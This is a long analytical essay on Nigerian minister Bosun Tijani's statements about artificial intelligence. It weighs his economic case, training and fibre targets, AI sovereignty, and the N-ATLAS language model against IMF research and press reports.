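# Bosun Tijani on artificial intelligence: opportunity, risk and sovereignty

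## Who is Bosun Tijani, and where has he set out his views on AI?

Bosun Tijani is a Nigerian technology entrepreneur who has been his country's Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy since August 2023. Before that he ran Co-Creation Hub (CcHUB), a centre for start-ups that he co-founded in Lagos in 2010. As minister he speaks for Africa's most populous country, with well over 200 million people, and he has often spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) at home and abroad. He wants African governments to treat AI primarily as a way to raise productivity, and he wants Africans to build some of it themselves. He also thinks Nigeria cannot leave it to richer countries to work out how Nigerians should govern AI.

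### From CcHUB to the ministry

Tijani studied economics at the University of Jos in Nigeria, took a master's degree in information systems and management at Warwick in 2007, and holds a doctorate in innovation and economic development from Leicester. His early jobs were in Europe. According to his World Economic Forum biography, *Bosun Tijani*, he ran programmes at the International Trade Centre in Geneva that helped exporters in sub-Saharan Africa use information technology to market their goods. At an organisation called PERA, he coordinated innovation agencies across Europe and tried to align their differing methods for turning research into products.

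CcHUB is a co-working space and incubator. It gave very young companies somewhere to work, found them mentors, ran funding schemes and opened up other resources that founders needed. It later expanded to Kenya, Rwanda and Namibia. How much difference it made is harder to establish. The World Economic Forum's biography of Tijani describes CcHUB as a "vital catalyst" for African technology. *H.E. Dr 'Bosun Tijani*, a profile from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency whose council he chairs in 2026, uses the same words. Both organisations probably took the wording from one handout, so their praise should be counted as a single source that is hardly independent.

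Tijani's move into government surprised people in the industry. President Bola Tinubu appointed him without having met him, African Business reported in *Bosun Tijani*, an early 2024 interview.

In that interview, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Tijani described himself as a social scientist who looks at everything as a social system. His example was digitising government, where software is one part of the job and the minister also has to work with a civil service that will push back. His answer was to look for people inside government who already wanted the change and organise them. Days earlier he had launched #DevsInGovernment, a community for technology staff across the federal government, reasoning that officials cannot support a project they know nothing about.

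His doctoral research was on a closely related subject, the "network perspective" on innovation, which explains a country's capacity to adopt and adapt new technology by the links among its firms, universities and agencies. He applied the same idea to AI in October 2024, when he launched the AI Collective with help from the foundation Luminate. He described it as a community of practice in which researchers, start-ups and civil society groups would produce knowledge, train people, fund start-ups and document the work. In 2026, CcHUB was the research and design lead for the London meeting on his proposed National AI Trust.

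He also told African Business that, coming from start-ups, he sees everything, including difficulties, as "an opportunity to build". He took the same view at Moonshot, a technology conference in Lagos, where he responded to the complaint that AI systems have little information about Africa by calling it a business opportunity for Africans, as TechCabal reported in *Nigeria's tech minister Bosun Tijani says AI will transform Nigeria*. This outlook suits an incubator, which expects many of its companies to fail and moves on to the next. It is more awkward in a minister, because someone who describes every shortage as a business opportunity can be slow to accept that a shortage weakens his plans.

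There is little evidence of what Tijani thought about AI before 2023. Neither biography lists an essay, paper or talk on the subject from his CcHUB years, though both are short and may leave things out. His doctorate, which concerns innovation in general, is the closest thing in them to an early statement.

### What the minister and NITDA can decide

CcHUB could only persuade people. A Nigerian minister can also give orders, within limits that matter for judging what Tijani promises.

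The ministry sets policy for telecommunications and the digital economy. Tijani told African Business that it funded 45 AI research projects in his first four months. It also brought in more than 120 experts of Nigerian descent to draft its AI strategy. The ministry coordinates three agencies. The Nigerian Communications Commission regulates telephone and internet companies, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission polices the handling of personal data, and the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) issues standards and guidelines for information technology.

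Tijani showed his authority over the agencies most clearly in July 2026, when he met the heads of all three and then told them to stop implementing or enforcing recently introduced rules on internet platforms, online intermediaries and other cross-cutting matters. Existing rules would stand while the ministry worked out a single national framework, Ojuokaiye (2026) reported in *Federal Govt Suspends New Internet, Digital Platform Regulations*. The agencies, including NITDA, therefore make their own rules, which had begun to overlap, and the minister considers himself entitled to halt them. Each agency has its own founding statute, so whether it has a legal duty to obey him is a separate question, which an order issued after a friendly meeting does not test. The order did not single out AI, though future AI rules could easily count as cross-cutting.

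Neither the minister nor NITDA can pass a law or set the National Assembly's timetable. In October 2024 Tijani said that a digital economy bill, which would give digital signatures legal force and make it easier to exchange data, was at its first reading in the Assembly, and that he hoped it would become law by the end of that year. Other ministers are responsible for electricity and schools, which critics tell him to fix before he talks about AI.

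Tijani cannot control private investment either. The government's National Digital Cloud Policy aims for $750 million of private investment in cloud and data infrastructure over 24 months, according to ThisDay's *FG Canvasses Increased Investment in AI to Drive Digital Economy* (2026), but that target depends on other people's spending. Tijani has been fairly open about this dependence. He told the Oxford Global Think Tank that government can invest in foundations for AI but businesses have to build the growth on top of them, as Jeremiah (2026) reported in *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*.

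NITDA's director-general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, speaks publicly for the agency, and press coverage tends to conflate him with Tijani because they appear on the same stages. At the trade fair GITEX Nigeria in September 2025, it was Abdullahi who cited a projection that automation could enlarge the world economy by 20% within five years. Condia's report of that day, *Africa can't afford to be left behind in AI* (2025), also credits NITDA with the Three Million Technical Talent programme (3MTT), a training scheme that belongs to the ministry. Abdullahi's arguments are often compatible with Tijani's, but they are not evidence of Tijani's views.

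### Terms that recur in his statements

A large language model is an AI system that learns to interpret and produce language by training on large amounts of text. A low-resource language has little digital text or recorded speech for such a system to learn from, but it can still have many speakers. Tijani told a summit in Kigali that some African languages have more than 50 million speakers, according to Techsoma's *Africa's Youth Is Our AI Superpower* (2025). Nigeria's government-backed model, N-ATLAS, covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Ibibio and Nigerian-accented English.

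Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to decide how people build, run and govern AI on its territory, including who controls the data, computing power, models and skills. Definitions vary in what they cover. At GITEX Nigeria in August 2026, Abdullahi included everything from internet connections and data centres to models.

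### Where he has spoken, and how far to trust each form

None of Tijani's main statements on AI is a signed essay, which would be the best evidence of his views because he would have chosen every word and had time to reconsider. His World Economic Forum author page has a biography but no articles. Tijani represented Nigeria when it signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI in November 2023, as Nairametrics reported in *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* (2023). But 28 governments had to agree on the wording, so the declaration shows what Nigeria committed to and is poor evidence of his own opinions.

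The fullest account of his thinking is a long interview with the journal Le Grand Continent, geopolitique.eu's *A Conversation With Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's Minister of Innovation* (2024). It prints the questions along with his answers, so a reader can tell which ideas he volunteered and which the interviewer put to him. It also records predictions that others can check, such as the one about the digital economy bill. The African Business interview is a less reliable guide to his views, because its reporter chose the quotations, joined them with paraphrase, and was clearly charmed by him.

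Press reports of speeches are reliable for direct quotations but less reliable for the rest. For example, two reporters covered Tijani's remarks on sovereignty at Kigali in April 2025. In *Africa's Innovation Potential Takes Center Stage at Kigali AI Summit* (2025), Tih reports him saying that African countries must first be clear about what they want from AI and what they can contribute, and can then collaborate without compromising their sovereignty. Techsoma reports him speaking of Africa seizing the opportunities of AI "without compromising sovereignty", but doesn't mention the first step. He may have made both remarks, but if he made only one, the difference matters, because in Tih's version governments have something to do before they sign anything. Headlines are even less reliable. In TechCabal's headline, Tijani says AI "will" make Nigeria an economic powerhouse, but in the article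 he says it "can".

A report can also attribute a view to Tijani while quoting someone else. After a town hall that the BBC and the UN held in New York in September 2025, Africa Renewal's *Africa and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributed a defence of regulation to both Tijani and Morocco's digital minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, but the quotation that follows is hers. The reporter's summary that Tijani agreed is quite possibly fair, but it doesn't indicate his reasons.

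When Tijani was due to address the University of Lagos, Olubunmi Ajala, who heads the national centre for AI and robotics, delivered the speech for him, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria can't undermine transformative potential of AI, communication minister warns*. A speech delivered this way is reasonable evidence of the ministry's position but weaker evidence of Tijani's own views, because he was not there to depart from the script or take questions. George Akume, the Secretary to the Government of the Federation, also spoke through a representative at GITEX Nigeria 2026, where he called for the country to become a "builder, producer and exporter" of AI, words that could easily be mistaken for Tijani's.

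Publicity material needs the most care. The UK government's press release *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), issued during the Bletchley summit, includes two short paragraphs from Tijani among tributes from eight other officials and executives to a new £80 million funding programme. His paragraphs do not mention danger, but We Are Tech Africa reported in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities* that he also spoke at the summit of the need for safe, ethical and inclusive development. Anyone who relied on the press release alone would have taken him for a pure enthusiast. The quotations from the London meeting of June 2026 come largely from Warwick Business School, which hosted the event and counts him among its distinguished alumni, so they are more useful as a record of what he said than of how well the audience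 received it.

His ministry publishes a weekly newsletter about him. The February 2025 edition, *#WeekInReview* (2025), refers to him as "Dr. Tijani", while the April 2026 edition, *#WeekInReview* (2026), is in the first person but is still not a signed essay. The newsletter is useful for establishing where he was on a given date, but not whether a programme worked. In August 2025 TIME magazine put him on its TIME100 AI list of influential people, which the ministry announced in *Honourable Minister, Dr. 'Bosun Tijani Named Alongside Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Others* (2025). The listing is recognition by journalists, not evidence of results.

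His main statements on AI as minister are these:

| Date | Venue | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Statement in a press release; press quotation | UK government; We Are Tech Africa |
| February 2024 | African Business (he spoke at Davos) | Reported interview | African Business |
| October 2024 | Moonshot conference, Lagos | Press report of an on-stage interview | TechCabal |
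| October 2024 | Le Grand Continent | Full interview, questions and answers | geopolitique.eu |
| April 2025 | Global AI Summit on Africa, Kigali | Press quotations | Tih; Techsoma |
| September 2025 | GITEX Nigeria, Abuja | Press quotation from a speech | Condia |
| September 2025 | BBC/UN town hall, New York | Quotations in a UN report of a panel | Africa Renewal |
| June 2026 | National AI Trust convening, London | Quotations in the host's press releases | Warwick Business School |
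| Reported November 2026 | Oxford Global Think Tank | Press quotations | Jeremiah |

The table does not include events just because Tijani attended them. He also travelled to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where he and President Tinubu met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The line-up for ITU's *Nigeria's Digital Economy*, a session at a UN forum in 2026, listed him as a panellist.

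## Why does he say Africa should pursue AI now, and does the argument hold?

Tijani made his economic case for AI in pieces, mostly in two interviews in 2024 and a speech at GITEX Nigeria in September 2025. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Productivity in African farming, health care and schooling is very low.
2. AI can raise it.
3. African countries start from "almost zero" in these sectors, so they can build new systems without first dismantling old ones.
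4. AI widens the gap between countries that adopt it and countries that don't.
5. So delay will cost Africa more than haste.

The first two steps come mainly from his conversation with geopolitique.eu, the third from African Business and the fourth from the GITEX speech. The fifth is a safe inference. At Moonshot, he said leaders would have failed their people "if we sleep on artificial intelligence", as TechCabal reported.

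The first step in his argument is hard to dispute. According to Ishaku's report for NITDA, Tijani said at GITEX that Nigerian farmers average 2.5 tonnes of maize per hectare, compared with 10 to 12 in Brazil. *Unlocking the Potential*, by an International Monetary Fund (IMF) team (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), puts typical crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa at 25–33% of what they could be.

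AI looks useful on farms, but it can't close most of that gap between Nigeria and Brazil. Schindler and colleagues cite randomised trials in five African countries, including Nigeria, in which digital advice raised yields by up to 15%, or by 20–30% when farmers also got complementary inputs. A 30% gain would take the Nigerian average from 2.5 tonnes to about 3.3. Tijani also spoke of precision farming that cuts input costs by as much as 95%, but the IMF team's example is a South African company that monitors crops with drones and achieved 15% higher yields with 15% less pesticide.

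Outside farming, the evidence makes a stronger case for AI than Tijani's brief remarks do. He told geopolitique.eu that AI could personalise teaching where there are too few teachers and help clinicians diagnose more accurately. Schindler and colleagues cite a six-week chatbot tutoring programme in Nigerian secondary schools that produced gains equal to roughly two years of schooling. That effect is so large that researchers should replicate it before ministers base plans on it. They also cite a Kenyan study of nearly 40,000 patient visits, in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%.

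The third step, leapfrogging, has a good precedent in mobile phones, which spread across Africa without landlines having to spread first, and mobile money followed. Tijani had something like this in mind when he told African Business that he hoped to see another sector become as strong as fintech within the government's first four years, which end in 2027. But people could skip landlines because mobile phones replaced them, and AI does not replace electricity or an internet connection. A clinic that has never kept digital records could adopt AI without removing old software, but the system would have no records to work from.

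Steps three and four are also in tension. If starting from nothing is an advantage, latecomers should catch up, but Tijani said at GITEX that countries still catching up "will find it even more difficult". The two claims are consistent only if the advantage depends on a country having the electricity, internet connections and skills to use it. The IMF team's numbers are some evidence that it does.

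### Where the 4% comes from

In July 2026 Tijani got what looked like strong outside support. *Nigeria’s AI Moment* (Esene, 2026), an article by his media adviser, Isime Esene, reported an IMF estimate that widespread AI adoption could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over a decade. It quoted Tijani as saying that the analysis "strongly validates the direction of our Strategic Blueprint", the ministry's plan for the digital economy.

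The estimate comes from the paper by Schindler and colleagues. For each sector, they multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of firms and workers that use it and by the saving on each task. They then add up the sectors, weighted by size, and allow for the extra investment that higher productivity would attract.

Under today's conditions, productivity rises by only 0.2% over ten years and GDP by 0.4%. For Europe and the Western Hemisphere, the productivity gain is about 1%. To reach the headline figure of 4%, the team changes the assumptions. AI spreading into more kinds of work adds 0.3 percentage points of productivity, faster adoption adds 0.8, and a much larger effect on farming adds another 0.8, which brings the total productivity gain to 2.1%. The other 1.9 points, almost half of the headline figure, come from additional investment that the model assumes will follow.

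Esene includes the word "widespread" and mentions bottlenecks, but leaves out the 0.4%. Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026) included both the possible 4% gain and the warning that it could be negligible without reforms.

Tijani can fairly say "validates" if he means that the IMF team and his ministry list similar requirements, but not as a claim about delivery, which the team did not assess. On 3MTT, the team describes the programme's aims and warns that Africa will struggle to keep its AI specialists without more computing power on the continent.

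The tenfold difference between the two scenarios is good evidence for Tijani's fourth step and makes delay expensive. But the urgent spending it points to is on electricity, networks and skills, which take years to build. Schindler and colleagues say the region can benefit without being at the technological frontier.

### What one farm can show

When geopolitique.eu asked Tijani for examples of AI creating jobs, he described his own farm, where probes exchange data with satellites and drones photograph the land. (The published text reads "probes in the store", possibly a slip for "soil", since he praised soil sensors at GITEX.) Young people just out of university move to the countryside to run the drones, handle the images and keep the farm connected. He counts these as jobs that farming could not create before.

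This can happen, because new equipment needs people to look after it, and the work may appeal to graduates who would never consider ordinary farm labour. But Tijani didn't say how many people he hired, what they earn, whether yields rose, whether anyone else lost work, or what AI does on the farm. Probes and drones gather data, and a farmer could read much of it without AI. Tijani also used to run a technology hub, which made him unusually well placed to set up such a farm.

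The tools with the best evidence are much cheaper. Schindler and colleagues cite a study of an AI advice service delivered by text message, whose users had 16.6% higher yields and 23% higher farm income over one season than a matched group of farmers. Such a service suits smallholders with basic phones, but it creates hardly any jobs on the farm. Tijani's farm is an example of new jobs and the text service is an example of higher productivity, but his argument requires both at once. Both might happen if richer farmers spend more locally or if processing plants grow up around them, though one farm isn't enough evidence to tell.

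### "Job gains" and the people Nigeria is training

Tijani told geopolitique.eu that people in the global North fear losing jobs to AI, while "we are creating more jobs with it". According to Africa Renewal, he told a BBC and UN town hall in September 2025 that "Africa shouldn't be worried about job losses when it comes to AI" and should focus on "job gains", because the continent will be home to 40% of the youth population.

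Africa's young population is a reason to expect many workers, but it doesn't show who will employ them. Schindler and colleagues expect sub-Saharan Africa to need up to 15 million new jobs each year by 2030, which makes that young population a reason for worry too. Another panellist, Nthanda Maduwi of the Ntha Foundation, accepted that some jobs would go and welcomed it, because many of them are clerical posts that involve managing donor funds and writing reports.

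Tijani has a point on the broad numbers. The IMF team classes about 77% of jobs in the region as having low exposure to AI, meaning that current systems can do little of the work. Most of these jobs are in farming, informal services and other manual work. AI is therefore unlikely to cause mass unemployment in the near term. But among the exposed jobs, more are at significant risk of replacement (about 13% of all jobs) than are likely to benefit (nearly 10%). Nigeria is also more exposed than the regional average because its mix of jobs is closer to that of an emerging market.

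His case is weakest for the trainees of 3MTT. Tijani wants the programme to make Nigeria a "net exporter of talent", and he told African Business that its workforce could have a global impact comparable to India's. India's technology industry grew largely by doing routine coding and office work for foreign companies. The IMF team puts routine clerical work high on its list of jobs at risk and cites studies in which AI raised programmers' productivity by almost 60%. At that rate, five programmers can do the work of eight, and a company that needs three fewer people may well first cut the beginners it hires abroad.

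Cheaper software could also increase demand for software, so the total number of programming jobs may not fall. The IMF team's exposure estimates can't settle the question for 3MTT because the occupational data are coarse and the exposure measures date from 2021 and 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI. Still, telling Africans not to worry is least convincing for the people Tijani's own ministry is preparing for this market.

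Tijani's best reply is his warning at the same town hall that training people "without providing the enabling environment and absorptive capacity" will leave them without opportunities. Absorptive capacity means employers and institutions able to use the new skills. On this view, a 3MTT graduate's best prospect is a Nigerian clinic, farm or bank that has barely begun to use software, where AI makes a beginner more useful, and IT exports might be secondary. There is some evidence that technology can create local jobs in this way. According to research that Schindler and colleagues cite, employment in connected areas rose by 4–10% when undersea internet cables reached Africa.

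The reply is good, but if the jobs depend on domestic employers, the number of people trained is a poor measure of success and "net exporter of talent" is the wrong slogan.

### Is it too early?

Critics in Nigeria say its plans for AI are premature because the country lacks reliable electricity and decent schools. TechCabal reported that Tijani answered at Moonshot in October 2024 that if you are going to be visionary, "there's absolutely no way you focus on weaker problems".

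This does not answer the critics' objection that AI won't work without electricity. Even if a lack of vision is the bigger problem, AI needs just as much power. Schindler and colleagues treat electricity as a central constraint on rapid AI adoption. In the surveys they use, 78% of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report routine power cuts, with average losses of 8.4% of annual sales, and 86% of Nigerian firms own or share a generator. By September 2025, Tijani himself was telling GITEX that affordable connectivity and clean energy were the foundation for AI.

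He could have given better answers. On schools, he could have said that a shortage of teachers is also a reason to try AI tutoring, and that some of the tools work offline or by text message. He could also have pointed out that the AI programmes are cheap. The AI Collective launched with $1.5 million, which would do very little for a national grid. The fibre network costs far more, about $2 billion, but Nigerians would want it even without AI. Tijani makes this last point well when he talks about Chinese farmers who sell their produce by livestream from their villages.

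Data centres are the hardest case because they need constant power. Schindler and colleagues suggest that a data centre can help here too, since one large, reliable customer may persuade investors to build a power station. They add that it may instead take electricity from everyone else, depending on how governments write the contracts.

### Five foundations

By November 2026 Tijani had a more orderly answer. Jeremiah reported that Tijani, speaking at the Oxford Global Think Tank, named five foundations a country needs to benefit from AI: connectivity; compute (processing power) and data infrastructure; data; skills and research capability; and policy and institutions. Electricity is not on the list. He may include it under infrastructure, but the omission is odd given the criticism he has faced and his own remarks at GITEX.

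He wants businesses to build on these foundations, while the state pays for things like the fibre network and shared computing capacity for researchers. That division is sensible but blurred in practice, since a firm that runs its own generator is already paying for a foundation the state has not supplied. Reform alone may also not attract enough private investment. In the African infrastructure sectors with the most private participation, about half of all projects relied on public support such as co-financing or guarantees, and Schindler and colleagues expect the same for AI.

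Connectivity is the foundation with the clearest numbers. Project BRIDGE would add 90,000 km of fibre to an existing backbone of about 35,000 km. In October 2024 Tijani told geopolitique.eu that this would probably take three to five years and would not connect anyone in the next year or two. He described stopgaps, including a project to connect all 774 local government secretariats.

The start date then slipped. In early August 2026 he said the funding and contracts were complete and laying would begin "in a few weeks' time", allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported. Later that month Anuforo (2026), in *Will 90,000km fibre move Nigeria from buffering to better browsing?*, gave October as the start date and asked whether this was "just another flowery promise". In October an industry forum urged the government to speed up the project and make power more reliable, according to THISDAY's *FG Urged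 to Accelerate Fibre Rollout Project Delivery to Close Connectivity Gap* (2026). Tanner's *Nigeria starts work on Project BRIDGE fibre network* reported on December 4, 2026 that construction had officially begun with a groundbreaking ceremony in Katsina. So very little of the 90,000 km, if any, can have been laid yet.

In September Tijani said the work would take three years instead of the original five, according to *Nigeria set to complete $2B fiber optic rollout in 3 years* (Onukwue, 2026). Three years from the ceremony is December 2029, slightly more than five years after the 2024 interview, so the shorter schedule mostly makes up for the late start. *FG's Digital Project to Deliver 90,000 Kilometres of Fibre Across 36 States* (Prompt News, 2026) gave 2028 as the finishing date, with more than 200,000 schools, health facilities and other sites to be connected. Finishing by the end of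 2028 would mean laying nearly 120 km a day from now, and even the three-year schedule needs about 82 km a day.

An independent company, Bridge Open Access, has at least been created to oversee delivery, O'Grady reported in *Nigeria’s Project BRIDGE enters a new phase*.

The ministry aims to train three million people. Tijani said in Kigali in April 2025 that President Tinubu wanted one million technical jobs, and that the ministry would have to train more people than that to fill them. He said at least 5% of the trainees, or 150,000 people, would specialise in AI and machine learning. By the town hall five months later, the share was 4%, or 120,000.

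Training is far behind the target. In a January 2026 headline, Techsoma credited 3MTT with "transforming 135,000 lives", which is 4.5% of the target. If that is everyone trained since the launch in October 2023, the programme was reaching about 5,000 people a month and would need almost 50 years to train the rest at that pace. The pace may not be the main worry, because training can speed up more easily than cable-laying, particularly online. The president's goal was a million jobs, and when Tijani gives the training target, he does not say how many trainees have found work.

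## What does he mean by African control over AI, and how far has Nigeria got?

Tijani rarely uses the word "sovereignty". In Kigali in April 2025, he wanted Africa to adopt AI without compromising its sovereignty. In a statement published in July 2026 by GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' trade body, he hoped that joint work on African languages would strengthen "Africa's digital sovereignty". People around him rely on the word much more. Abdullahi's definition ranges from cables to models. In TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people*, the marketing head of Awarri, the Lagos company that built N-ATLAS, presents the whole project as a matter of sovereignty.

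Tijani talks about control in terms of skills, languages and having a hand in what gets built. He told GITEX Nigeria in 2025 that Nigerians should be able to use AI "on their own terms", according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria bets on AI to preserve indigenous languages*. In July 2026 he described Africa's opportunity as "not simply to adopt Artificial Intelligence, but to help shape its future" (Nnamani, 2026, *Nigeria unveils continental AI initiative ATLAS Network*). He is asking for less than Abdullahi does. A country can have good engineers and a model that works in Yoruba while renting its computers from Amazon, which is roughly Nigeria's position now.

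### Why not just buy it?

Tijani's main argument, which he gave to geopolitique.eu in October 2024, is that a country can't get the most from AI by "just buying it off the shelf", though he doesn't object to Nigerians using ChatGPT. His examples of what Nigeria could add are all the data its government has generated since its creation and the archive of the Nigerian Television Authority, the state broadcaster. He said nobody will get the value out of these by "just shipping the data to someone", so Nigeria has to build the capacity at home.

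A foreign company could train a model on the tapes if Nigeria sent them, and Tijani doesn't say why that would fail. One possible reason is that the people who can follow an old Hausa broadcast, or who know which ministry's figures to distrust, mostly live in Nigeria. That is a reason to employ Nigerians. Another is that Nigeria loses its bargaining power once a copy has left, which is a reason to keep the data. Neither requires Nigeria to have its own model, though both make one more useful.

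There is good evidence for his premise that existing models lack Nigerian knowledge. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria, and on the same questions about Britain and the United States. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and 49–50% on the other two countries. The three strongest scored 66–79% on Britain and the United States, but no model scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language. Letting the models answer Yoruba or Hausa questions in English hardly helped, so their errors came mostly from missing facts rather than difficulty writing in those languages.

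The test is narrow, since 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one survey report, and a chatbot with web search could look many of them up. Tijani's argument is strongest for material that a chatbot can't look up, such as a tape that nobody has digitised.

It is also where Nigeria seems to have done least. Eleven months after the interview, on a podcast recorded during the UN General Assembly, he spoke of the television tapes and was still asking listeners to "imagine using that to train an LLM", according to Extensia's *MTN champions Africa's digital future* (2025). Awarri's published list of text sources for N-ATLAS includes the BBC's Pidgin service and the newspaper Punch, but not government records or the television archive.

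His remark at Moonshot about African data as a business opportunity fits less well with this argument. The customers with the most money for training data are presumably foreign AI companies, and selling to them means sending the data abroad. Nigeria could reconcile the two by licensing copies and keeping the originals, but Tijani has not spelled out any such arrangement.

It is also unclear who would earn the money. In Gulf Times' *From Swahili to Zulu, techies develop AI language tools* (2024), Michael Michie of Everse Technology Africa asked who owns a language and who benefits when a company trains AI on it. Vukosi Marivate, a co-founder of the South African lab Lelapa AI, worried that making everything open would make it harder to pay contributors. The same article describes Nigeria's plan to gather speech from volunteers.

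### How Nigeria built N-ATLAS

Tijani announced the model on April 19, 2024, after a four-day AI workshop in Abuja. The government had launched a project to build Nigeria's first multilingual large language model, though Nairametrics (2024) reported that it had "launched" the model itself. The project's partners were Awarri, NITDA, NITDA's centre for AI and robotics, and data.org, which CoinGeek describes as an initiative of Mastercard and the Rockefeller Foundation.

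Awarri was a surprising choice. People of Color in Tech's *Meet The Small Startup Behind Nigeria's Multilingual AI Model* (2024) reports that Silas Adekunle, known for a toy robot sold in Apple's shops, founded the company with Eniola Edun in 2019, and that it was new to this kind of work. *Nigeria's Awarri Team Expands to 120 Staff, Pioneers Multilingual AI Model* (Ranjan, 2024) reports that by July 2024 it had 120 staff and more than 500 3MTT fellows collecting data. The plan was for more than 7,000 fellows, a number Tijani still spoke of in the future tense in September 2025.

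Awarri started by collecting speech through a website it built, LangEasy, where thousands of Nigerians recorded themselves in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Efik, Ibibio and Pidgin. Awarri's staff then cleaned, transcribed and labelled the recordings. Its lead engineer, Sunday Afariogun, told TechCabal that many Nigerians speak these languages fluently but cannot write them. He wants a farmer to be able to ask in Hausa about planting maize without needing to read.

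The text data was gathered differently. Awarri Technologies says on the model's public information page, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, that it took existing sets of questions and answers, translated them with Google Translate and OpenAI's models, and had people check and correct samples. It also added material generated from Nigerian websites. The resulting dataset has about 392 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with about 318,000 examples in English and 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Translation is a cheap way to teach a model Yoruba, but it adds little information about Nigeria.

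Tijani unveiled N-ATLAS in New York on September 21, 2025. It consists of four speech recognition models and one that reads and writes text. Awarri made the text model by taking Meta's Llama-3 8B and training it further on new examples. The speech models are based on OpenAI's Whisper Small, according to Open Source For You (2025).

Earlier that month Tijani had said at GITEX that "the only way for Nigeria would be to have our own foundational model", as quoted in TechCabal's *Nigeria pushes indigenous languages into AI with homegrown LLM*. N-ATLAS isn't Nigeria's own foundational model in the usual sense, because it was adapted from Llama, which Meta built. Adapting Llama was a sensible decision for a small company with little money, and Tijani could have defended it openly.

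### Is it any good?

N-ATLaS-LLM is clearly better than the model it started from. *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), an independent evaluation, compared it with Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama-3 on seven kinds of task, including translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension. The table shows the average scores from that evaluation, the ratings from Awarri's human testers and the results on Nigerian statistics.

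| Language | Awarri's human rating (out of 5) | Task average, Llama-3 | Task average, N-ATLAS | Nigerian statistics, N-ATLAS | Nigerian statistics, best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.21 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 15% | 29% |
| Hausa | 3.98 | 28.9 | 44.1 | 12% | 29% |
| Igbo | 3.87 | 27.7 | 38.7 | 6% | 31% |
| Yoruba | 2.69 | 24.4 | 38.4 | 8% | 24% |

N-ATLAS also gained eight points in English, so some of the improvement probably comes from better general training rather than from the new languages. It does best when the user supplies a few worked examples. With five examples, its score rose from 39% to 70% at identifying which of about 40 possible requests a Hausa speaker was making, the kind of task a bank's or clinic's phone line needs to handle.

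N-ATLAS does badly on facts. The best American model got three times as many Nigerian statistics right in Yoruba. N-ATLAS is a small model, and Afolabi and colleagues did not expect it to come first. They conclude that closing the gap would take either a far larger model or deliberately teaching a model African facts. The second option is close to what Tijani proposed doing with the archives, so the study supports his argument better than it supports the model his ministry commissioned.

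The speech models may turn out to be the more useful half. Awarri's own figure for their accuracy is over 80%. If that is the share of words they get right, up to one word in five could still be wrong.

There is little sign so far that the models are widely used. Bilesanmi Faruk of Lena, a Lagos education start-up, was building the Yoruba and accented-English speech models into an offline learning app in 2025, according to TechCabal's *The FG released an AI model for Nigerian languages*. In August 2026 the text model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed 259 downloads in the previous month. That is very low for a model meant as a national foundation, although downloads are a poor measure of users, since one download can serve many people and others may be using copies.

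The licence may be part of the reason. The ministry and Awarri call N-ATLAS open source, but any project with more than 1,000 active users in a 30-day period needs a separate commercial licence from them. Most definitions of open source rule out such limits. Awarri lists government services among the intended uses, and almost every national service would exceed the limit. The ministry can presumably give itself permission, so the cap will mainly affect start-ups like Lena.

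### Which languages, and was it the first?

The list of languages has changed since 2024.

| Language | Promised in 2024 | Version 1.0, September 2025 | Tijani's list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo | Yes | Text and speech | Yes |
| Nigerian-accented English | Yes | Speech (the text model also handles English) | Yes |
| Ibibio | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Yes | No | No |

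Jeremiah reports the November 2026 list, in which Tijani said the model could communicate in Ibibio. Tijani may have meant a newer version, or the recordings, since people did record Ibibio for LangEasy. More oddly, TechCabal reported in 2025 that Awarri had also released a Pidgin model, but the licence lists four speech models and none is for Pidgin. Leaving Pidgin out would be a loss, because many Nigerians use it with people who don't share their first language.

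Tijani told geopolitique.eu that Nigeria had started building the first "multimodal and multi-language" large language model in Africa. That claim was already doubtful when he made it. By June 2024 Lelapa AI was selling VulaVula, which transcribes and translates in Zulu, Sesotho, Afrikaans and English, and in August 2024 it released InkubaLM, a much smaller language model that covers Yoruba, Hausa and three other African languages. Lelapa trained InkubaLM from scratch, which Awarri did not do with N-ATLAS. Nnamani more narrowly calls N-ATLAS Africa's first "government-backed open-source" model, which is plausible because of the qualifier "government-backed".

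### Whose money and whose computers?

By September 2025 the model had $3.5 million in seed funding from partners including Meta, Google, Microsoft and two UN bodies, UNDP and UNESCO. Meta also supplied the base model, and Google supplied some of the translation. Awarri rents computing power from Google and Amazon. Afariogun told TechCabal that Nigeria had no data centres able to support large-scale training, and that waiting for them would only put the country further behind.

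Some of these kinds of dependence are more serious than others. Awarri already has its copy of Llama-3, and Meta would find it very hard to take back, though Nigeria can't make Meta release a better one. N-ATLAS also doesn't need a foreign cloud to run, since Afolabi and colleagues ran it on a single graphics card. But to train the next version, Awarri needs large numbers of rented chips, and the companies that own them can raise the price or refuse to rent them out.

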